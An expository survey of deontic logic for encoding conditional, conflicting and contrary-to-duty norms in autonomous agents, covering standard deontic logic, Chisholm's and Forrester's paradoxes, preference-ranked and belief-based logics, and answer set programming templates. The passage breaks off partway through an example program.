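# Encoding conflicting, conditional and contrary-to-duty norms for autonomous agents

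## Norms that conflict, depend on circumstances or follow a violation

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, prohibited or permitted, possibly under a condition. Laws, workplace policies and safety instructions consist largely of norms. An autonomous agent (a robot or program that selects its own actions) can work with these norms only if they are written in a form a computer can use. Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation and permission, supplies most of the tools for writing them this way. Its modern form goes back to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists later used it to specify databases, access policies, fault-tolerant systems and groups of interacting agents.

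Consider a robot that delivers parcels in a town. Its operator has given it five norms:

- The robot ought to deliver each parcel by noon.
- If a pedestrian is within two metres, the robot ought to slow to walking pace.
- The robot ought to stay off the roadway.
- The robot ought to make way for wheelchair users.
- If the robot has not delivered a parcel by noon, it ought to message the recipient.

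The norm about pedestrians is conditional because it requires nothing on an empty street. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, treat norms in general as having this form, "IF conditions THEN conclusion". The norms about the roadway and about wheelchair users are compatible on a wide pavement, but on a narrow one the robot can make way only by rolling off the kerb. This is a normative conflict, a situation in which two norms both apply and complying with one means violating the other. The norm about messaging the recipient is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that takes effect when the agent violates another obligation.

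### Norms and constraints

An engineer could try to build some of these rules in as hard constraints, which the system cannot breach. For example, a robot whose motor cannot exceed six kilometres an hour does not need a norm against driving at twenty. A norm, by contrast, can be breached, and it still holds afterwards.

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, drew this distinction for databases. A person's age never decreases, so a personnel record in which it does is an error. But borrowers can break the rule that library books must be returned within three weeks, because the library does not control them. A database that rejected every record of an overdue book would be wrong about the world and useless to a librarian trying to get the books back. In their proposed encoding, borrowing a book creates an obligation to return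 it within three weeks. If the borrower fails to do so, a marker for that particular violation becomes true, which creates an obligation to pay a two-dollar fine.

The original obligation remains in force while it is being violated. Parent and van der Torre (2017) note in *Detachment in Normative Systems* that a driver who goes too fast is still obliged to obey the speed limit. If the duty vanished the moment someone broke it, there would be nothing to call a violation.

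Choosing between a constraint and a norm is partly a design decision. In their *Introduction* to deontic logic and its uses, McNamara and Prakken observe that physical enforcement is often the best way to keep users away from files, but that some settings need more flexibility, and the aim there is to detect unwanted behaviour rather than prevent it. The robot's operator might cap its top speed in hardware but leave the roadway rule as a norm, because an ambulance crew may one day need the whole pavement.

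### Standard deontic logic

The best-known formal system in the field is standard deontic logic (SDL), a tidied version of von Wright's proposal. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call the name a misnomer because specialists no longer regard the system as a standard. Nearly all later work is still compared with it, however.

SDL has one basic operator. OA reads "it is obligatory that A", where A describes some state of affairs. The other two notions follow by definition, with ¬ for "not":

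- Prohibition: FA means O¬A. A is prohibited when its absence is obligatory.
- Permission: PA means ¬O¬A. A is permitted when its absence is not obligatory.

Under this definition, the robot may cross the park if no norm addresses whether it may. Broersen and colleagues report that logicians now also work with more specific kinds of permission, including explicit permissions and permissions that create an exception to an existing obligation. For example, a park keeper who expressly admits delivery robots gives them an explicit permission, which this definition does not distinguish from the absence of a ban.

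O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which all of that world's norms are met. OA is true in a world exactly when A is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and PA is true when A is true in at least one. The only other requirement is that every world has at least one ideal alternative. A world need not be among its own ideal alternatives, so obligations can be violated. For example, "the robot delivers by noon" can be obligatory in a world where the robot is late.

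The corresponding proof system consists of ordinary propositional logic and three additions:

- **Necessitation rule:** if A is provable, then OA is provable.
- **Axiom K:** O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it is obligatory that A implies B, then A's being obligatory makes B obligatory.
- **Axiom D:** OA → PA, or equivalently ¬(OA ∧ O¬A). Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.

The necessitation rule makes every logical truth obligatory, for instance that the robot either delivers the parcel or does not. Von Wright rejected the rule because nobody could breach such an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the rule as mostly a convenience, which keeps SDL inside a well-understood family of logics.

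Necessitation and K together imply that whatever follows logically from an obligatory thing is itself obligatory. If A logically implies B, then A → B is provable, necessitation gives O(A → B), and K gives OA → OB. Since "the robot delivers the parcel" implies "the robot delivers the parcel or burns it", an obligation to deliver the parcel yields an obligation to deliver or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, originally about mailing a letter. Meyer and colleagues regard it as harmless for computer systems, and taken alone it probably is, since burning the parcel would still violate the obligation to deliver it.

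Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that there is always an ideal alternative world. If A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

### Deontic explosion

Now put the robot on the narrow pavement with a wheelchair user coming towards it. Let A stand for "the robot moves onto the roadway". Making way requires A, and the roadway norm requires ¬A, so the encoding contains both OA and O¬A. By axiom D that is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. One might hope to escape by deleting D, but the remaining principles are enough to do the damage:

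1. OA and O¬A (the conflict).
2. O(A ∧ ¬A) (necessitation and K allow two obligations to combine into one).
3. OB, for any B whatever (A ∧ ¬A logically implies every B).

The derivation works whether B is "the robot drives into the canal" or "the robot does not drive into the canal". Logicians call this result deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, a conflict leaves the set of ideal alternatives empty, and any claim is trivially true of all members of an empty set.

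The second line looks like the one to give up, but restricting it is not enough to prevent the explosion. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested that two obligations should combine only when they are jointly consistent. This keeps the step available where it is needed, such as for concluding "honour your father" from "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother". Parent and van der Torre show that the explosion still occurs under this restriction. By the reasoning behind Ross's paradox, OA yields O(A ∨ B). That obligation is consistent with O¬A, so the two may combine into O(¬A ∧ B), and OB follows as before. A conflict-tolerant logic therefore has to weaken some other principle as well, and several rival proposals differ on which one.

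*Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought' (2009)* starts from the observation that normative conflicts seem commonplace, although SDL makes them logically impossible. A defender of axiom D, which rules out such conflicts, can appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", since no agent can do both A and ¬A. A defender can also use the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which applies to an act because of the kind of act it is, and a duty proper, which remains after the competing duties have been weighed. Perhaps duties proper never conflict. However, Ross held that a person who is right to break a promise still recognises a prima facie duty to keep it, so the representation needs to include the weaker duty too.

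The people who write a robot's norms sometimes write rules that conflict. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) discusses a set of norms that requires a person both to leave the room and not to leave it. Something is wrong with such a set, but its norms are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other in the way that two statements can. A statement about the set, such as "according to these rules, John ought to leave", can be true or false. The legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón argued on this basis that one should be able to give a consistent description of an inconsistent rulebook. That seems right for a robot, because an encoding in which one conflict makes everything obligatory does not help the operator find the two rules that conflict.

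### Factual and deontic detachment

A conditional norm puts an obligation in force only when some inference detaches the obligation from its condition. Two kinds of inference could do this.

**Factual detachment** means inferring "B is obligatory" from "if A, then B is obligatory" and the fact that A is true. For example, under the rule that a robot ought to slow to walking pace if a pedestrian is within two metres, the robot ought to slow down once a pedestrian is that close.

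**Deontic detachment** is the inference from "if A, then B is obligatory" and "A is obligatory" to "B is obligatory". Suppose the robot ought to deliver a parcel, and ought to collect a signature if it does. Then it ought to collect a signature. This helps with planning, because the robot can make sure it has a working signature pad before it sets out.

SDL offers two ways to write a conditional norm, and each supports only one of these inferences. The form A → OB allows factual detachment by ordinary logic, while O(A → B) allows deontic detachment by axiom K. Using both forms together can yield opposite obligations once an agent has broken a duty, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with four sentences about a man and his neighbours.

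Deontic detachment is also doubtful when more than one agent is involved. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example that the logician David Makinson attributes to Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1000 and so ought to pay him, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. Few people would conclude that Peter ought to write a receipt while John has paid nothing. Makinson traced the problem to the simple notation, which omits when each obligation falls due and who bears it. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore let an agent assume that it will fulfil its own duties when it works out what else it ought to do, but not that others will fulfil theirs. For example, the recipient of a package may be obliged to be at home, but a delivery robot would be unwise to plan as if the recipient will be there.

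### Three tasks for an encoding

McNamara and Prakken list three uses of deontic logic in computer science: specifying how a system should ideally behave, reasoning about the gap between ideal and actual behaviour, and directing the system when conditions fall short of the ideal. A closely related division for an agent with a set of norms separates three tasks with different inputs and outputs.

The program derives the obligations in force from the norms and the current facts. For example, if the parcel is still on board at ten past twelve, the program should derive the obligation to message the recipient.

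A program that checks compliance takes the norms and a record of what happened and returns a verdict. If the robot missed the noon deadline but sent its message promptly, it violated the deadline and complied with the messaging norm. The obligations that a logic derives may not be enough for this check. Some logics derive only obligations that are consistent with the facts, so the noon deadline disappears from their output once the robot has missed it. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention that this loss is called the "drowning problem". The output may still be a good guide to what the robot should do next, but an auditor who relied on it would find no violation.

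*Choosing an action.* The program needs the norms, a list of available actions, some estimate of their effects, and usually a goal. At five to twelve, the robot may be able to meet the deadline only by cutting across the roadway. Deriving its obligations returns both the deadline and the roadway norm, which leaves the choice open. SDL cannot settle the choice because it sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, and both options are non-ideal. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that many situations require a trade-off between violations. A program that makes such trade-offs needs some ranking of norms or outcomes, which a compliance checker does not need.

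In all three tasks, the agent needs a representation of conditional norms, conflicts between norms and contrary-to-duty obligations. Without conditions, the robot would have to crawl through empty streets or ignore the pedestrian rule. Without contrary-to-duty obligations, it would have no instructions once it missed the noon deadline, which is when the recipient most needs to hear from it. Without a way to represent conflicts, the operator would have to foresee every combination of circumstances in which two sensible rules conflict. Broersen and colleagues add that autonomous agents must be able to take norms into account when deciding whether to follow or violate them, which presupposes that the agent can represent a violation and what comes after it.

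The three kinds of norm also affect one another. On the narrow pavement, a circumstance brings two norms into conflict, so the robot cannot avoid violating one of them, and the violation may trigger a further obligation, perhaps to report the incident. Most of the formal systems proposed so far do not model such interactions, according to *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025).

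## Chisholm's neighbour and the duty that arises when another is broken

The four sentences that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 concern a man who neglects a duty to his neighbours. In the version that McNamara and Prakken give, the man is Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
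4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation. If Jones is going to stay at home, he should at least not leave his neighbours waiting for him. People often get into this kind of position, so the four sentences should be consistent. They also seem independent, meaning that none follows from the other three. No encoding in SDL preserves both consistency and independence.

### Contradiction or redundancy

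Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The "ought" in sentence 2 applies to the whole conditional, while in sentence 3 it applies only to the part after the "if" clause. A literal encoding that keeps this difference gives the first four lines below.

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g
5. Og → Ot (line 2 and axiom K)
6. Ot (lines 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (lines 3 and 4)
8. Ot ∧ O¬t (lines 6 and 7)
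9. ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) (axiom D)

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. Deontic detachment produced line 6 and factual detachment produced line 7, so the contradiction comes from allowing both.

Deleting axiom D removes line 9 but does not help much, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Line 8 still follows, which puts Jones in a dilemma, though nothing in the story suggests he is in one. By the deontic explosion, that single dilemma also makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

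The other option is to move the "ought" in one or both conditionals. Sentence 2 can become g → Ot, and sentence 3 can become O(¬g → ¬t). This gives four encodings in all:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Defect | Duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Inconsistent | To tell and not to tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | Not to tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | To tell |
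| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies | None |

The formula g → Ot follows from ¬g because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. For the same reason, if Jones stays at home, it is true that if he goes, he ought to burn his neighbours' house down. The formula O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og because Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional beginning "if Jones does not go" is true there. By the same reasoning, O(¬g → t) also follows, so under this encoding silence is no longer preferable to a false promise.

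The redundancy is more harmful when sentence 3 is written as O(¬g → ¬t), because an operator could then delete the sentence without losing any conclusions. The rule g → Ot is redundant only while Jones stays at home. Once he goes, Ot follows from it.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, used a theorem prover to find such defects. In their version, a person ought not to steal but does. He ought to be punished if he steals and ought not to be punished if he does not. They translated the SDL formulas into description logic, a family of languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them, and ran the result through Hyper, a general-purpose prover. Hyper found the literal encoding inconsistent. They test whether a sentence is redundant by replacing it with its negation. If this produces a contradiction, the sentence follows from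 the rest. An operator with hundreds of norms could run the same checks.

Furbach and colleagues prefer the encoding in the second row of the table, which is consistent and lets the thief's actual behaviour trigger his punishment. But it has a defect that neither check detects. In SDL, "he ought not to steal" and "he ought to be punished" together imply "he ought to be innocent and punished". Likewise, Jones ought to go and not tell anyone, which sentence 2 was meant to prevent. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity. It arises because SDL has only one set of ideal worlds, so the duty a man broke and the duty that arises from breaking it must both be fulfilled in those worlds.

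### Ranking the worlds that are not ideal

Jones will not reach an ideal world, so he needs a comparison between the others. Von Wright had introduced a suitable notation in 1956, the dyadic (two-place) operator O(B/A), meaning "B is obligatory given A". Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 interpreted it with a preference ordering on possible worlds, and Lennart Åqvist developed formal systems for it. On their reading, O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best of the worlds where A holds. An unconditional obligation OB is the special case in which A is a logical truth, so it concerns the best worlds overall.

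For Jones there are four combinations of going and telling, which one might rank from best to worst like this:

1. Jones goes and tells them.
2. Jones goes without telling them.
3. Jones stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. Jones tells them he is coming and stays at home.

Og is true because he goes in the best world. O(t/g) is true because, of the worlds in which he goes, the one where he tells them is better. O(¬t/¬g) is true because, if he doesn't go, saying nothing is better than falsely promising to come. Sentence 4 means that the actual world is one of the two lowest-ranked worlds.

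The sentences are now consistent and independent. Swapping the bottom two worlds makes only O(¬t/¬g) false, and swapping the top two makes only O(t/g) false. If staying at home in silence ranked first, only Og would be false.

Chisholm's sentences do not determine the whole ranking, however. They rank going and telling first, and they rank staying at home silently above staying at home after promising to come. Going without telling could come second, third or last. Anyone who programs an agent has to settle its place, because the agent may have to choose between turning up unannounced and staying at home.

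The dyadic operator stays consistent by giving up a principle that conditionals in SDL obey. O(B/A) no longer implies O(B/A ∧ C), because C may be false in all the best worlds where A holds. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but it hardly follows that I should if you ask and I know it contains poison. Likewise, Jones has a general obligation to tell, and an obligation to stay silent given that he does not go.

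### What the agent cannot conclude

Suppose that Jones, or a robot in his place, knows he is not going and wants to decide whether to tell his neighbours he is coming. He has O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, but he cannot infer O¬t from them. That inference, called factual detachment, fails on this semantics because O¬t concerns the best worlds overall, and in those Jones tells his neighbours. Deontic detachment is still valid, so Og and O(t/g) yield Ot, which means Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he is staying at home. McNamara and Prakken point out that adding factual detachment to the system would bring back Chisholm's contradiction.

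The agent needs some principle for choosing which of the facts it knows go into the condition. If it asks what is obligatory given ¬g, it gets the right answer about telling, but O(¬g/¬g) is also true, since Jones stays at home in every world in which he stays at home. If the agent conditions on everything it knows, whatever has happened turns out to be obligatory and Jones's violation disappears, as in the drowning problem.

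### The temporal solution

One such principle is to condition only on what the agent can no longer change. Until it is settled that Jones will not help, deontic detachment applies and he ought to tell his neighbour he is coming. After that, his duty to help lapses, factual detachment applies and he ought not to tell, so the two conclusions never hold at the same time.

The principle works well for a variant in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On Monday you promise a friend to help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. You ought to apologise on Saturday if you break the promise, but not if you keep it. Until Friday, you ought to help and then not apologise. If Friday passes and you haven't helped, you ought to apologise. The account relies on distinguishing when an obligation is in force from the time it is about. Broersen and colleagues give the example of an obligation,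 in force now, to be at the dentist's tomorrow. The delivery robot's duty to message a recipient after missing the noon deadline fits the same pattern.

Chisholm's own example does not fit the temporal account, because Jones has to decide whether to phone before it is time to go. He could still go at that point, since, as McNamara and Prakken observe, deciding not to help does not make it impossible to help. Whether he goes is not yet settled, so on the temporal account he ought to phone and announce a visit he does not intend to make.

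José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded by allowing an agent's decisions to fix what happens too. Their system derives ideal obligations, which depend on what is fixed regardless of what agents decide, and actual obligations, which depend on what is fixed given their decisions. Someone who has decided to break the promise to help on Friday is ideally obliged to keep it and not apologise, but actually obliged to apologise. These obligations don't contradict each other because they are of different kinds, and the system still records that the person has violated the promise.

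The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to this. The word "ought" does not seem to change its meaning between "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologise". It is also unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, and both cannot, because nobody can keep the promise without apologising and also apologise. I would add that if actual obligations are the ones to act on, an artificial agent can therefore remove a duty from its list of things to do simply by deciding against it.

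### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a harder case in 1984, in which Smith kills his mother. Smith ought not to kill her, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently.

Let m stand for "Smith kills his mother" and k for "Smith kills her gently". The natural SDL encoding is O¬m, m → Ok and m. Factual detachment gives Ok. Killing someone gently is a way of killing them, so k implies m, and Ok implies Om by the reasoning behind Ross's paradox. Smith therefore ought to kill his mother, which contradicts O¬m. Writing the conditional as O(m → k) would avoid the contradiction, but that formula follows from O¬m and so is redundant, as before.

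The temporal solution needs a moment when the first duty has lapsed and the second can still be met, but here there is none, because the killing and its gentleness happen together. As long as Smith can refrain from killing his mother, he ought to, and once he has killed her it is too late to be gentle. McNamara and Prakken doubt that distinguishing ideal from actual obligations helps either, since the duty not to kill one's mother is hardly a mere ideal.

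They mention two other ways out. One, inspired by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, is to treat only the gentleness as obligatory. The killing is then a circumstance of the duty, not part of its content, so Om does not follow. The other is to reject the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

A preference ordering handles the case without referring to time. The worlds where Smith does not kill his mother are best, those where he kills her gently come next, and those where he kills her in any other way are worst. It is then true that Smith ought not to kill her (O¬m) and that, if he does, he ought to do so gently (O(k/m)), but false that he ought to kill her (Om). Norms for a household robot can have the same structure. Its owner might forbid it to touch a valuable old vase, and add that it must handle the vase with care whenever moving it is unavoidable.

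### A planner with a ranking

The vase example comes from Claßen and Delgrande's 2020 paper *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, which puts rankings of this kind into a form that planning programs can use. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In it, a situation is a history of actions, such as "put on a napkin, then eat a pizza". GOLOG is a programming language built on the situation calculus. Programmers use it to combine basic actions into sequences and choices, and roboticists have used it to control mobile robots.

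In this system a norm has the form "if the agent is committed to doing X, it ought to do Y", where X and Y are actions. Actions can carry details, so "murder gently" is a more specific version of "murder". To rank the available actions, the method sorts the norms into levels:

1. Start with the full set of norms.
2. Find the exceptional norms in the set. A norm is exceptional if the agent cannot do what its condition describes while complying with every norm in the set.
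3. Keep only the exceptional norms as the next set, and repeat until no norms are left.
4. Give each action the number of the first set with which it fully complies, counting the full set as 0.

Complying with both of Forrester's norms means not murdering anyone. The norm about gentleness is exceptional because its condition is a murder, so it is the only norm in set 1, and set 2 is empty. Refraining from murder gets rank 0, murdering gently gets rank 1, and any other murder gets rank 2.

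Chisholm's example involves two consecutive actions, and Claßen and Delgrande add norms about what to do immediately before or after something else. Telling and then helping is the only sequence that complies with all three norms, so it has rank 0. Only the norm against telling without helping is exceptional. Every sequence that does not begin with telling complies with that norm and has rank 1, while telling and then not helping has rank 2.

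The agent does not need factual detachment to use this ranking, because it takes account of the facts by dropping the sequences it cannot carry out. If a flood has closed the road to the neighbours' house, every remaining sequence has rank 1 or 2, and the agent chooses one in which it keeps quiet.

Claßen and Delgrande make this work in an ordinary planner by adding a counter to the domain description. The counter starts at 0, and each action increases it by that action's badness, which in Forrester's case is 0, 1 or 2, as above. Chisholm's case also needs a marker recording whether the previous action was telling the neighbour. A planner then searches for a way to reach its goal with the lowest total, using the same techniques that minimise fuel or time. They prove that, under certain conditions, the counter always agrees with the ranking. One sufficient condition is that the norms do not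 refer to any facts that change. All their examples meet this condition, but many rules about traffic lights or pedestrians would not.

The ranking has some odd results. Turning up unannounced and staying at home in silence both have rank 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer helping. The counter also does not record that Jones has already done his duty. Under the formula for Chisholm's case, every action that does not directly follow telling adds 1, including anything Jones does after helping.

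Claßen and Delgrande report another problem with their own method. They encode a norm against eating with one's hands and another that one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. The method correctly prefers eating pizza by hand to eating it with a fork, but it ranks even eating pizza by hand below eating no pizza. They trace this to the ranking method, which comes from research on reasoning about what is normal. Eating pizza is an exception to the general rule, and the method ranks unusual cases as worse.

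### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) keeps factual detachment and restricts what an obligation can be about. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) Each obligation or prohibition must apply to a single basic statement, such as "the car moves right", so an obligation to do "A and B" or "A or B" is not well-formed. The restriction has a precedent in Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy in which each command has a single goal.

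This blocks several familiar derivations. Ross's paradox requires an obligation to mail or burn the letter, which the syntax does not allow. The deontic explosion requires O(A ∧ ¬A), which is also not allowed, so an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without making everything else obligatory. A program can treat statements such as "moving right is obligatory" as ordinary basic statements and reason about them with classical propositional logic.

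The designer writes conditional norms explicitly, as **O**(B|A) for obligations and **F**(B|A) for prohibitions. These are separate statements, and a false condition does not make them true. An axiom provides factual detachment, so **O**B follows from **O**(B|A) and A, and a corresponding axiom holds for prohibitions. The logic has no axiom for deontic detachment.

The paper does not work through Chisholm's sentences, but its axioms are enough to do so. The sentences can be encoded as Og, **O**(t|g), **F**(t|¬g) and ¬g. Factual detachment then yields a prohibition on telling, and nothing yields an obligation to tell. The four statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. Forrester's case is also consistent, because the logic has no rule that turns an obligation to kill gently into an obligation to kill. Jones is still obliged to go and also forbidden to tell. The logic cannot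 combine these into a single obligation, so it cannot express the pragmatic oddity, but that may not remove the oddity.

To choose an action, the designer gives each norm a positive weight, and the agent looks for the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose that failing to go costs 3, going without telling costs 1, and telling without going costs 2. The results can be set beside the ranks from the GOLOG planner:

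| What Jones does | Planner's rank | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 0 | 0 |
| Goes without telling | 1 | 1 |
| Stays at home, does not tell | 1 | 3 |
| Tells, then stays at home | 2 | 5 |

Breaking both the contrary-to-duty norm and the original one always carries a higher penalty than breaking the original one alone, whatever the weights. Engesser and Ciabattoni note, however, that the designer must choose the weights carefully where several norms interact. If the penalty for going without telling were 4 in this example, and Jones had no way to tell his neighbours, he would do better to stay at home than to go and help them. Chisholm's sentences leave a gap in the ranking, which the designer fills by choosing the weights. The absence of deontic detachment matters less here than it might, since an agent that compares whole decisions will choose both to go and to tell anyway.

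A norm's condition can refer to what the agent believes. Suppose an autonomous car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on its right. If the norm prohibits moving right when the car believes there is a cyclist, the prohibition doesn't apply when the car is unsure. A traffic authority would presumably want the prohibition to apply whenever the car considers it possible that there is a cyclist, which covers that case.

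Under uncertainty, the best decision given the car's beliefs can also differ from the best decision given the facts. In one example, moving right is obligatory if an emergency vehicle approaches, with weight 1, and forbidden if there is a cyclist, with weight 2. The car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching but does not know whether there is a cyclist. It assumes the worst case, in which moving right violates the norm with weight 2, so it stays where it is and violates the norm with weight 1. If there was no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm.

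Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the discrepancy by rewriting the norms. The car ought to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it has not ruled out a cyclist. Under these norms, the unsure car violates nothing by staying put. They prove that the two perspectives always agree when norms depend on the agent's own beliefs in this way and those beliefs are true.

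The drawback of this agreement is that the rewritten norms demand less. A car whose sensors never rule out a cyclist has no false beliefs about cyclists, so it could block every ambulance and still comply fully. The logic cannot express an obligation to hold a particular belief, so the designer would have to add a norm requiring some action, such as checking the right-hand side.

Norms written in terms of beliefs also make the computation easier. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate such a decision problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy some logical constraints and may break others for a set penalty. Each norm becomes a breakable constraint whose penalty is the norm's weight. The translation takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, but the solver may still need a long time. They have proved the translation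 correct but have not yet implemented it or measured its speed. The translation also does not cover norms that depend directly on facts the agent is unsure of, such as the original rule about the cyclist.

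## The cottage fence and the difference between an exception and a violation

Chisholm's and Forrester's examples contain duties that arise from violations, but no exceptions. In 1996, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot published a set of rules for holiday cottages that has both. Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, gives three rules to this effect:

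1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. If it has a fence, the fence must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

The colour rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. It presupposes that the owner has broken the ban on fences, and the ban stays in force. An inland owner with a white fence is still in breach, and the authorities could order her to take the fence down. The seaside rule is an exception. The ban does not apply by the sea, so an owner there can put up a fence without breaking it. On Hatschka's reading, she may paint the fence any colour, because the colour rule only concerns fences that violate the ban.

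SDL cannot represent either rule properly. The colour rule has the same problem as the gentle murderer, because an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence. The seaside rule contradicts the ban directly, because permission in SDL is just the absence of a prohibition.

### When a violation is written as an exception

If a programmer encoded the colour rule as an exception, the ban would read "no fence, unless it is white", and the inland owner with a white fence would comply fully. An auditor would find no violation, the owner would owe no fine for breaking the ban, and an agent deciding what to build would have no reason to prefer an open garden to a white fence. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, object that this encoding partly loses the original obligation. Painting the fence white makes things better,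 but there should still be no fence.

The opposite mistake is to treat the seaside rule as a contrary-to-duty rule. Owners by the sea would then be in breach and would have to paint their fences white.

Prakken and Sergot used the cottage example to criticize attempts to handle contrary-to-duty rules with nonmonotonic logics, in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions. Parent (2026) recounts in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* that the ban disappeared in these systems as soon as someone violated it. This is called the drowning problem. It is a useful test for the encodings below because most of them rely on a nonmonotonic language.

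### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy a program's rules. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

```
ban :- cottage, not sea.
```

This means "there is a ban if there is a cottage and no evidence that it is by the sea". A rule without conditions, such as `cottage.`, is a fact. A rule may also have several conclusions joined by "or", at least one of which must hold. A rule without a conclusion is a constraint, which eliminates any set of statements in which all its conditions are true.

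ASP has two kinds of negation. Strong negation, `-sea`, means that the cottage is definitely not by the sea. Default negation, `not sea`, means only that the program cannot derive that it is. Default negation allows exceptions. From the rule above and the fact `cottage`, a solver derives the ban, but it no longer does so if the programmer adds the fact `sea`.

The sets that a solver returns are called answer sets. They never contain both a statement and its strong negation. To test whether a candidate set S is an answer set:

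1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not B` where B is in S.
2. Remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
3. Check that S satisfies the simplified rules and that no smaller part of S does.

A program with the two rules `white :- not brown` and `brown :- not white` has two answer sets, {white} and {brown}. For the candidate {white}, step 1 deletes the rule for brown and step 2 turns the rule for white into a fact. The smallest set that satisfies this fact is {white}, so the candidate passes. The candidate {brown} passes by the same reasoning. The set {white, brown} fails because step 1 deletes both rules and leaves no support for either colour. A programmer can use this pattern to represent an open choice.

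Constraints of this kind are absolute. A weak constraint is one that the solver may break at a price:

```
:~ fence, not white. [1:2]
```

The first number is a weight and the second is a level. An answer set that contains a fence but no white paint incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest total penalty at the highest level, then breaks ties by the total at the next level down, and so on. One penalty at level 3 therefore outweighs any number of penalties at level 2.

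### A common core and six templates

Hatschka and colleagues write norms as weak constraints, so that an agent can break a norm at a cost. Each of their programs begins with the same eleven rules, which they call the common core. For every action X that the programmer lists, the core makes three guesses: X is obligatory or not, X is forbidden or not, and the agent does X or not. It then eliminates every set in which an action is

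- both obligatory and forbidden,
- obligatory but not done, or
- forbidden but done.

Four combinations remain: the action is obligatory and the agent does it, it is forbidden and the agent refrains, or it is neither and the agent either does it or doesn't. Two weak constraints add a penalty of 1 at level 1 for each obligation and each prohibition, which stops the solver from adding norms that nobody issued.

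A programmer encodes an obligation by penalising its absence rather than stating it as a fact. In the templates below, `O(a)` means that a is obligatory and `Do(a)` means that the agent does a.

| Kind of obligation | Template | A penalty applies when |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -O(a). [w:l]` | a is not obligatory |
| Conditional | `:~ -O(a), condition. [w:l]` | the condition holds and a is not obligatory |
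| Disjunction | `:~ -O(a), -O(b). [w:l]` | neither a nor b is obligatory |
| Conjunction | `:~ not both. [w:l]` with `both :- O(a), O(b).` | a and b are not both obligatory |
| With an exception | `:~ -O(a), not exception. [1:2]` | a is not obligatory and no exception is known |
| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -Do(a), -O(b). [1:2]` | the agent does not do a, and b is not obligatory |

For a prohibition, the programmer writes `F` in place of `O`.

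The conjunction template avoids a known difficulty with SDL. Someone who has promised to bring a salad ought to buy lettuce and dressing. SDL splits this into two separate duties, so a person who cannot get lettuce must still buy the dressing. Under the template, the missing lettuce incurs the penalty regardless. The solver leaves out a duty to buy dressing because it would only add to the total penalty.

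### Three cottages

The templates give the following program for the cottage, where `F(fence)` means that a fence is forbidden:

```
act(fence).   act(white_fence).
Do(fence) :- Do(white_fence).
:~ -F(fence), not sea. [1:2]
:~ Do(fence), -O(white_fence), not sea. [1:2]
```

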